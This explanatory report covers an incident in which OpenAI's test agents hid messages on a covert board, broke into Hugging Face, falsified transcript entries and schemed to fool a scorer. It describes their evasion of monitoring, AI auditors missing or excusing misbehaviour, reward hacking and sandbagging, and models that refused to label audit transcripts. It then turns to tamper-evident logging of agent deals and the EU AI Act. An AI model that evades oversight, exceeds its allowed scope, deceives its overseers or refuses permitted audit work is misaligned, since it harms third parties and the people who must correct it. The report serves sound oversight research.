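| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
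| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests and connect the agents to Hugging Face |

The connection came about partly by luck. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials in response to its own break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says a favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was behind the attack by asking Hugging Face to revoke credentials that no longer worked.

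Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The alert of 27 June is the most troubling because the responders didn't lack access. They had found the board and knew which test the agents came from, but decided to let it run. OpenAI also says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or why the communication between agents mattered.

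Rebuilding the store on 6 July removed the old board and the flaw that had given agents administrator powers. The rebuild didn't change the model, which had been partly trained while agents were using an earlier board. Within about two days, the agents found a new way to leave messages.

The alerts were for side effects, namely a network scan, a crash and some odd account activity, rather than for the messages themselves. OpenAI had monitored its models' chains of thought before, but mainly when employees used them for coding, not in research tests like this one. It had also switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring was inadequate, which seems right.

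OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to research tests. It claims the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the system produces. People also have to respond correctly to an alert, and on 27 June an alert led to the wrong decision.

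A new rule about pausing may therefore matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when someone would have needed a reason to stop the run.

### Matching messages to agents

METR's copy of the main board came from a part of the store with about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these had names beginning with "zz", a prefix that put messages at the top of a reverse alphabetical list. Most were fragments, because folder names are short and agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

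They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought. They needed both sources because the messages made little sense by themselves. The first message on the board ended in "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". To understand it, a reader has to know that the agent was supposed to exploit a flaw whose output no other part of the program used. Other agents often understood such messages immediately, probably because they were copies of the same model with similar tasks. This similarity helped them from the first evening, before any shared language had time to drift.

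The board also had no reliable sender field. Agents wrote their own names into their messages, so any agent could post under any name. One admitted on 13 July that it had accidentally impersonated another, and several then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR could still identify senders by searching the transcripts for the action that had created each folder. It identified readers by looking for where an agent opened a message and reacted to it.

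This matching also showed how incomplete the transcripts were. In early August, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators looked for the agents that had written 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and found three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

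OpenAI then provided a much larger set, compiled with a simple search for any agent that had touched the board. This time, METR took 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. For another six, it found an agent that had probably written the message or the script that sent it. One remained unexplained. A sample of 100 is too small to distinguish between 95% and 99%, but the gap was clearly much smaller than before.

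The larger set added detail and also corrected a mistake. PHASEONE, a word the investigators had seen in many messages and assumed was a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. PHASEONE10841 had founded the board, and a successor with the same task, PHASEONE[big], became one of its main organisers. Someone who had only the messages could easily have described a project plan that didn't exist.

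The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so METR estimated it from moments when an agent saw a clock. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from the known times around it. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was nine hours off. The estimates are accurate enough to establish the hour when an agent joined the attack, but not always which of two agents had an idea first.

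### What the messages showed and what the reasoning added

About half of the messages and files were information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. The messages also showed that PHASEONE[big] gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

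Most of this work came from a mistaken belief. Within hours, the agents had discovered how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have submitted the flags they calculated.

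Some experiments could ruin an agent's chance of passing. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent wrote that the result would help hundreds of others and added "please honor commit".

The messages show that KAM1196A had made a promise and was late. Its chain of thought shows it weighing the irreversible loss of its remaining budget against fairness and the value to the others, then deciding to go ahead. METR couldn't confirm that it did, so the record provides good evidence of the promise and the reasons but not of the outcome.

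The transcripts were most useful for explaining why so many agents joined the attack. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online. The next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files. Hundreds of agents then dropped what they were doing and joined in. METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label all the reasons they gave:

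| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To look around for anything useful | 44 |
| Because of an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

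Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, though the exact numbers are uncertain because the investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. Someone who read only the messages, with their many orders and appeals, might have concluded that a few leaders had directed the attack. The agents' reasoning instead suggests that most of them saw a chance to get what they already wanted.

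The two reports differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR found that about 60% of the 100 agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' attempts, and that many were already confident their tasks had no solution. A company can protect the answers if agents want them, but if agents are worried about a scorer, it might help to tell them how the scoring works.

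The chains of thought also rule out an innocent misunderstanding in many cases. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few agents held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to e-mail a dataset's owner for access because it said this would be social engineering. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had thought of alerting a person. None did, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

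### Gaps in the record

Besides using the main board, the agents left messages in other parts of the store and shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the store, and METR's searches suggest that only a small minority took place elsewhere. That minority could still include something important, particularly if some agents wanted to keep it from the others.

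Most transcripts had small pieces missing. Some ended early, and sometimes an agent's computing environment reverted to an earlier state, which erased the most recent part of its record. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These statements could both be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, but neither METR nor OpenAI explains this in its report.

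Agents also tried to edit or delete messages on the board. METR never saw an attempt succeed, but OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had enough control over the store to make deletion feasible. Ideally, an investigator would have a copy of each message that was saved out of the agents' reach as soon as they wrote it.

### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions about what the agents did, how they worked together and why. The questions didn't cover the earlier boards in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how well OpenAI had detected and handled the incident. The account of who noticed what, and when, therefore relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements.

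OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it took out some quantities and technical details to protect its intellectual property. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought, so METR had to paraphrase the rest. The investigators couldn't question the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

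Critics have argued against calling such an investigation independent. A company that chooses the scope, edits the result and decides whether to invite the investigators back can influence them in several ways without asking them to say anything false.

METR's investigators concede in their report that they knew they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims and state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models.

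OpenAI invited the investigation team back twice and eventually gave it nearly complete data, without which the report would have been much weaker. But METR had asked for broader data on 3 August, and OpenAI at first preferred to continue with what the team had, because collecting more would take time. If the investigation had ended then, its conclusions would have been based on less than a third of the activity.

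METR's outside report still added a good deal that OpenAI's didn't. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the agents' instructions and the example messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference. It quotes the short note of 12 May and otherwise gives only a made-up example. METR printed dozens of real messages, along with the agents' names and the reasoning behind the messages, so readers can at least check some of METR's interpretations against the agents' own words.

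### How long it would take to read everything

If a person needed 30 seconds to read each of the 70,000 messages and files, reading them all would take about 583 hours. One reader working eight hours a day would need 73 working days. METR's three investigators would each need more than 24 working days, but they had six.

Reading the board live would also have been hard. The messages and files arrived over about 121 hours, so at 30 seconds each, nearly five people would have had to be reading at any given moment. A large company could staff that if it knew where to look. But 30 seconds is too short to read a file of program code or to look up what a message such as "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA" refers to.

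The transcripts are a far bigger problem because many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work.

### What the AI readers got wrong

METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and picked out examples for the investigators to read. This used roughly $400,000 worth of credits, or about $300 per transcript. That is expensive for reading one document, but far less than 100 hours of a specialist's time would cost.

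The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which gave the investigators a second record too long to check properly. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries, which METR discovered only on its third visit.

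More worryingly, the AI readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a routine diagnostic. The AI reader that summarised this didn't make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. METR had a second AI reader review the case, which suggested that the first had been too harsh because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

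A summary like this can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Checking each sentence against the transcript wouldn't reveal the problem, because the board had approved the change. A reviewer would have to ask whose approval counted, which in this case was Hugging Face's.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that their readers were lying to protect other agents, but aren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another company might have been better for at least some of the reading, because it would be less likely to share the same blind spots.

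Despite these problems, METR says it couldn't have done a comparable investigation in the time available without AI. A reasonable person would have avoided most of the errors but would have needed 65 years. The realistic alternative was to read a small sample by hand, and the first 285 transcripts show how misleading a poorly chosen sample can be.

The investigators also used the AI readers in ways that limited the damage from their mistakes. When a reader claims that a certain agent wrote a certain message, a person can check the transcript. A claim that something never happened, such as that no agent successfully deleted a message, is much harder to check because the reader may have missed an instance. METR's positive findings therefore deserve more confidence than its negative ones.

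### A test of AI auditors

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how often AI readers miss misbehaviour in transcripts of AI agents working on test tasks. They asked five models to find the cases that people at METR had already labelled. METR had previously tested two of the models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were newer.

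When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating) and about 80% of cases of sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do). In one case of reward hacking, an agent had altered the scoring program so that every answer passed. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable when it's important to catch nearly every case.

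An example shows why the two tasks differ so much. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in July. Suppose there were 30,000, of which 1,200 misbehaved. If an auditor caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag 960 agents correctly and 1,440 wrongly, and miss 240. It would therefore be poorly suited to finding all 1,200.

But the total of 2,400 alerts, or 8% of all agents, is enough to estimate how many misbehaved. If p is the share of agents that misbehaved, the share flagged is f = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p), so p = (f − 0.05) / 0.75. With f at 0.08, p is 4%, or 1,200 agents, which is the true number.

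This works only if the auditor's error rates are the same on the new transcripts as in the test. If the auditor wrongly flagged 7% of harmless agents instead of 5%, the same formula would give an estimate of almost 2,000 misbehaving agents. The transcripts in the Hugging Face incident were extremely long and involved agents working together, so error rates from agents doing separate test tasks may not apply. People would need to label a random sample of the new transcripts first.

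Some models may also refuse to analyze transcripts. Hall and Thompson tried to include two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both declined to label the transcripts. METR had a similar problem at first, when OpenAI's filters against hacking interfered with its AI readers, and OpenAI had to switch the filters off. An investigator without such an arrangement with the developer could be unable to use the best available model.

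Catching every agent matters less when the agents share a board. In the example, two out of five alerts are correct, so a person who checked ten at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one participant. That agent's transcript would lead the person to the board, and the board would lead to the other participants. An agent that misbehaved alone would leave one transcript among 30,000, and even if the auditor flagged it, a person would have to find that alert among about 1,500 false ones.

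## Records of dealings between agents of different organisations

METR could match messages to agents because one company, OpenAI, held all the records. When agents from two firms make a deal, each firm normally has only its own half of the evidence. Suppose a jam maker's agent buys jars from a glassworks' agent:

| No. | Sender | Message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Buyer | "2,000 jars, delivery by 14 May. Your price?" |
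| 2 | Seller | "0.50 each." |
| 3 | Buyer | "0.45 each." |
| 4 | Seller | "Accepted." |

The jars leave the glassworks on 14 May and arrive on 17 May. The jam maker complains that they are late, and the glassworks replies that "delivery" means handing the goods to a carrier. The glassworks also sends a bill for 940 instead of 900, because message 3 in its log contains an offer of 0.47 a jar. A better log could settle the disagreement about the price, but not the one about what "delivery" means.

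### Why neither firm has the whole record

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, or agents interact with unknown agents on the open internet. The jar deal would fall under the second setting if both firms traded on the same marketplace.

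Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for a problem between firms, where each firm logs its own agents but nobody can join the logs without shared identifiers and a shared way of auditing them. They use "oversight illegibility" for a problem that can arise even inside one company. Every agent's log may be readable, but no single log contains the whole discussion behind a decision because the discussion runs through several agents.

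The jam maker could have both problems. If its buying agent consulted a stock agent and a budget agent before sending message 3, the firm would have to reconstruct the exchanges between its own agents before asking for the glassworks' records.

The framework suggests attaching a readable summary of the sender, receiver, task and relevant context to handovers between agents, to make them easier to follow. It also proposes a test in which reviewers reconstruct finished jobs and point out where somebody could have intervened. The company would measure both the reviewers' accuracy and their confidence, which seems wise given how sure people felt about wrong answers in the Microsoft experiments.

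Better summaries inside one firm don't show what happens inside the other firm's agent. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for agents from different makers, deliberately treats each agent as opaque. An agent publishes a card listing its skills, and its counterparty sees messages, results and a task status such as "working" or "completed". The protocol doesn't require agents to share their reasoning, memory or tools. This lets a firm keep its price limits private, but the other firm has only the agent's report that a task is completed.

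There are few real disputes to learn from so far. In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly used agents internally or for narrow customer-facing tasks. The framework's closest example of procurement between firms is Pactum, whose agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still respond on the suppliers' behalf. The controls the framework proposes for deals between two firms' agents are therefore mostly untested.

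### Agreeing on words first

The firms could have avoided the argument by agreeing in advance on what "delivery" meant. Reid and colleagues recommend that shared rules define terms such as "delivery" and "authorise payment". A fixed message format isn't enough, because two firms can fill in the same "deadline" field and mean different things by it.

*A Practical System Architecture for Contract Automation* (Palm, Bodin and Schelén, 2024) describes agents that negotiate by filling in blanks, such as the quantity and the price, in an ordinary legal text that defines the terms. For the jars, the text would state whether they had to leave or arrive by 14 May. Each contract identifies its text by a code calculated from the wording, so neither firm can swap in another version later. Somebody has to write a suitable text first, which is easier for a standard purchase than for an unusual one.

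The Australian framework also suggests that both agents restate the terms in a fixed format before they commit, with a cooling-off period afterwards. Restating the terms might have exposed the misunderstanding about delivery. A cooling-off period of a day or two probably wouldn't have, because the jam maker had no reason to suspect a problem until the jars didn't arrive.

### A tamper-evident log with four messages

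To settle the price, the firms need a record that neither can change without the other noticing. A tamper-evident log provides this by using a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and in practice nobody can find a different text that gives that code.

Real codes are very long, so this example uses codes of two digits. Suppose the four messages have the codes 12, 47, 85 and 31. To combine two codes, the software multiplies the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits:

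| Step | Calculation | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combine messages 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365 | 65 |
| Combine messages 3 and 4 | 3 × 85 + 7 × 31 = 472 | 72 |
| Combine the two new codes | 3 × 65 + 7 × 72 = 699 | 99 |

The final code, 99, is called the root, and the whole structure is a Merkle tree. The firms publish or exchange the root as soon as the agents have finished.

When the dispute begins, the jam maker gives an arbitrator its copy of message 3, together with the codes 31 and 65. The arbitrator calculates the message's code, 85, and combines it with 31 to get 72. Combining 65 with 72 gives 99, which matches the root. The arbitrator now knows that this message was in the log when the firms exchanged the root.

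The glassworks' version, with a price of 0.47, has a different code, say 58. Combining 58 with 31 gives 91, and combining 65 with 91 gives 32. This doesn't match, so the glassworks' version can't be the one in the log.

If there were only a hundred possible codes, a forger could soon find a false message whose code matched the real one's. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, too many for such a search to be practical. Proofs also stay short as the log grows. Proving that a log of a million messages contains a particular message takes only about 20 codes.

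A simpler design links the records in a chain. In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, Roy and Singh (2026) calculate each record's code as h_i = H(c_i ‖ h_{i−1}), where H is the hash function, c_i is the record's content and h_{i−1} is the previous code. Changing one record changes every later code. But checking an old record against the latest code requires recalculating every code in between, which is why large logs use trees.

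Logging each message takes little time and storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per logged event. At that size, a million runs a day with a thousand events each would produce about half a terabyte of records daily. These records mostly contain codes that point to the content, so the firms also have to store the messages themselves. If both firms lost message 3, they couldn't recover the price from the code 85.

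### What an unchanged record leaves open

The log shows that nobody has changed a message since the firms exchanged the root, but not who wrote it. If only the glassworks kept the log, its software could have recorded 0.47 from the start. Each firm therefore needs to sign its messages with its own secret key. In the system that Palm and colleagues describe, agents exchange signed offers and acceptances, and each side stores everything it sends and receives. The glassworks couldn't then produce an offer of 0.47 with the jam maker's signature unless the jam maker's agent had sent one or someone had stolen the firm's key.

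A signed message can still be false, for example about when a shipment left the warehouse. Palm and colleagues, who worked with Volvo, the chipmaker NXP and the bank SEB, initially expected to use a blockchain, a shared record in which many computers check and vote on each entry. They changed their minds partly because only a few parties can observe a delivery or a repair, so the other voters would have to trust their reports.

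An agent may also send a genuine acceptance without the authority to do so. In an example from the Australian framework, a company lets its agent spend up to 20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant 10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiation. The agent has checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The log would contain a valid, unchanged acceptance. To prevent this, the agent would have to check its limit again just before accepting.

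A log covers only the channel that the firms connected to it. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which security researchers tricked an agent into opening a connection on Telegram to a bot they controlled. The original log could be intact and still contain nothing about what the agents said there. Roy and Singh concede that two parties could also make a deal by phone and then have their agents act out a negotiation to create an audit trail. A perfect log of that negotiation might make the sham more convincing.

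### AGTP-LOG, a public log of agents

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes AGTP-LOG, a tamper-evident log for AI agents. It adapts a method that already helps to expose wrongly issued website certificates. A company that runs agents would record when it creates, suspends, reinstates, retires or revokes an agent. AGTP-LOG doesn't record the agents' messages, so it could show that a glassworks' agent was active on the day of a deal, but not what price the agent accepted.

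The company signs the entries with a key the agent can't access, so the agent can't rewrite its own history. This would be useful, since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts in July 2026. But the jam maker would have to trust whoever ran the log for the glassworks' agent. Hood acknowledges that a dishonest operator could backdate entries, leave some out or show different logs to different people.

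Outsiders can detect different versions of a log by comparing roots. If the operator gives the jam maker a root of 99 and the glassworks a root of 32 for logs of the same length, at least one log is false, but the two companies will find out only if they compare roots. Hood suggests that independent witnesses could sign the root to confirm what they saw, but leaves the rules for this to a later version.

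AGTP-LOG is one person's proposal, not an internet standard. Hood submitted it independently to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many such standards, and the May 2026 version expired on 27 November. Someone would also have to fix a circular step before anybody could build the system exactly as described. A new agent's log entry has to include the agent's identifier, but the company is supposed to calculate that identifier only after it gets a receipt for the entry.

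### Missing identifiers and approvals

A log is of little use in a dispute if it doesn't identify the agent or the person who approved the deal. According to Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), researchers examined the four most widely used software frameworks for building agents and found serious gaps. Agents lacked persistent identifiers, and the frameworks kept no record of which people had approved which tasks.

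The article is an AI-written French summary of an opinion piece in *MIT Technology Review*. It does not name the frameworks or describe the researchers' method, so it is weak evidence about any particular product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Agents SDK has built-in tracing and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK has a permissions system, but that a company using either one has to add its own record of where data and instructions came from. This gap is related to the one in the French article but does not confirm it.

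*Auditable Agents* (2026) warns that a dashboard can record every prompt and tool and still fail an audit because it omits approvals or the identity of whoever made a request. Suppose a manager at the jam maker approved 0.45 but the agent offered 0.47. If the approval isn't in the log, the jam maker can't show that its agent exceeded its instructions, and the glassworks can't tell whether anybody approved the offer.

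Reid and colleagues say that mature standards already exist for linking an agent to a responsible person. Within a firm, the main task is to use them. Between firms, both sides must also accept the same identifiers, and the big suppliers of agent software may adopt incompatible ones.

### Showing only part of a record

Even firms with excellent logs have good reasons not to share them with each other. The chat room in Cambridge's logistics testbed, for example, would have let competing carriers see who each other's customers were. Sharing personal data is particularly risky because a firm can't take the data back once another firm has a copy.

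A Merkle tree lets the jam maker prove what message 3 was by giving the arbitrator that message and two codes. This is a form of selective disclosure, which means proving one fact while keeping the rest private. But short messages are easy to guess. Anyone with the code for message 4 could calculate the codes for "Accepted" and "Rejected" and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each message before calculating its code prevents this, as long as the firm keeps the number private until it has to reveal the message.

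The Australian framework suggests that agents use placeholders for personal data. An agent would write CUSTOMER_ID, and separate software would insert the customer's details only for recipients allowed to see them. If the log stores the placeholder, a firm should be able to delete the customer's details later without breaking the log.

Roy and Singh use a more advanced technique, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone check a statement without learning the information behind it. With each offer p, their agent proves that p_min ≤ p ≤ p_max without revealing either limit. Creating a proof took 80 milliseconds on a fast device. In the server hardware example, though, the proof would not help if the agent still used the old limit of 20,000.

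Before bargaining, the agents also check whether the buyer's highest price is at least as high as the seller's lowest. Both learn only "yes" or "no". Without this check, the success rate fell by 8 percentage points because agents wasted time on impossible deals. But a dishonest buyer could work out the seller's lowest price by repeating the check with different maximum prices, halving the possible range each time. If the seller's limit is a whole number from 1 to 64, six answers are enough. A real system would have to restrict how often the buyer can run the check.

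The offers also reveal information. Roy and Singh point out that large concessions followed by small ones suggest that an agent is close to its limit, and a quick reply suggests that the terms are acceptable.

In a test with 45 people, average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5 when participants could see a record of the agent's decisions, but this increase doesn't show that they trusted the right agents.

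### When visible bids keep prices high

Openness can also hurt customers by making it easier for sellers to keep prices up. Suppose two glassworks each sell 50 jars a day at 10, and a jar costs 6 to make, so each earns 50 × 4 = 200. If one secretly cuts its price to 9 and wins all the customers, it earns 100 × 3 = 300. But if everyone can see the bids and the rival matches the cut immediately, they share the customers again and each earns only 50 × 3 = 150, so neither gains by cutting its price.

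Agents can arrive at high prices without discussing them. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations that had adopted pricing algorithms. Where only two or three stations competed, profit margins rose by about 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Those algorithms weren't language models, but agents that run on language models have also arrived at high prices in simulations.

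The framework recommends that marketplaces look for suspicious price patterns and that firms monitor their agents' reasoning for signs of coordination. The marketplace would have to make the monitoring compulsory, because firms profit when their agents keep prices high. It could also let a supervisor see all the bids immediately while competitors saw them only after a delay, or never. The jam maker would still see every bid for its own order, but the glassworks couldn't respond so quickly to a rival's price.

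### Who should keep the record

Palm and colleagues compare three ways for firms to keep their contract messages:

| Who runs the system | Main advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trusted provider | Little work for the firms | The provider controls all the data |
| A group of members that vote on each message | Keeps working if some members fail or cheat | Slower, and confidentiality is harder |
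| Each firm for itself | Firms keep control and communicate directly | More work for each firm |

For the jars, signed copies kept by each firm would probably be enough. The jam maker has a strong reason to keep the offer of 0.45 and can show it to an arbitrator without the glassworks' permission.

A neutral custodian could add some protection without reading the messages. The firms would send it only the root, and it would record when the root arrived. The custodian could later prove that a log hadn't changed since then, and it would have no trade secrets to leak. If the firms worried about losing their records, the custodian could also store encrypted copies. The firms would have to agree in advance who could unlock the copies, for example an arbitrator with the consent of one firm.

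In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue for a common format for agents' records, with rules from the start about what to log, who may see it and how long to keep it. They think logging everything is too expensive, so companies should concentrate on risky uses. They cite network security, where companies may log only one data packet in a thousand. That works for spotting trends, but a sample of one message in a thousand would almost certainly leave out message 3. Companies would do better to keep every message that forms part of a deal and save money by logging less of the rest.

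### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on logging for high-risk AI systems, but they probably wouldn't apply to the jar deal because buying jars isn't listed as a high-risk use. High-risk uses include hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing their health insurance and safety functions in some products.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and let people monitor how the system works. The company that provides the system and the company that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. People must also be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it.

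These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Article 12 doesn't mention cryptography, so Hood overstates it in writing that it requires records whose origin can be verified cryptographically. The Act has no logging rule specifically for agents, but an agent that ranks job applicants is still a high-risk system and needs event logs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore understates the Act's requirements when it concludes that the Act doesn't require logs of agents' actions.

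Suppose a recruitment agency's agent recommends applicants to an employer's agent, which ranks them. Both agents would probably count as high-risk. If a message between them affected the ranking, there would be a good case for logging it as a relevant event, although the Act doesn't explicitly require firms to keep every message. Each firm would keep its own log, but neither would have to use the other's identifiers, join the two records or make them tamper-evident. The employer would have to be able to stop its own agent, but not the agency's.

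The survey argues that companies log too little because they pay for logging while others suffer the harm. This argument fits harm to the applicants better than harm to the two firms, which might need the messages in a dispute with each other. An applicant who was wrongly rejected has neither firm's log and may take a long time to suspect a mistake. After a year, both firms could have deleted the messages without breaking the Act's six-month rule.
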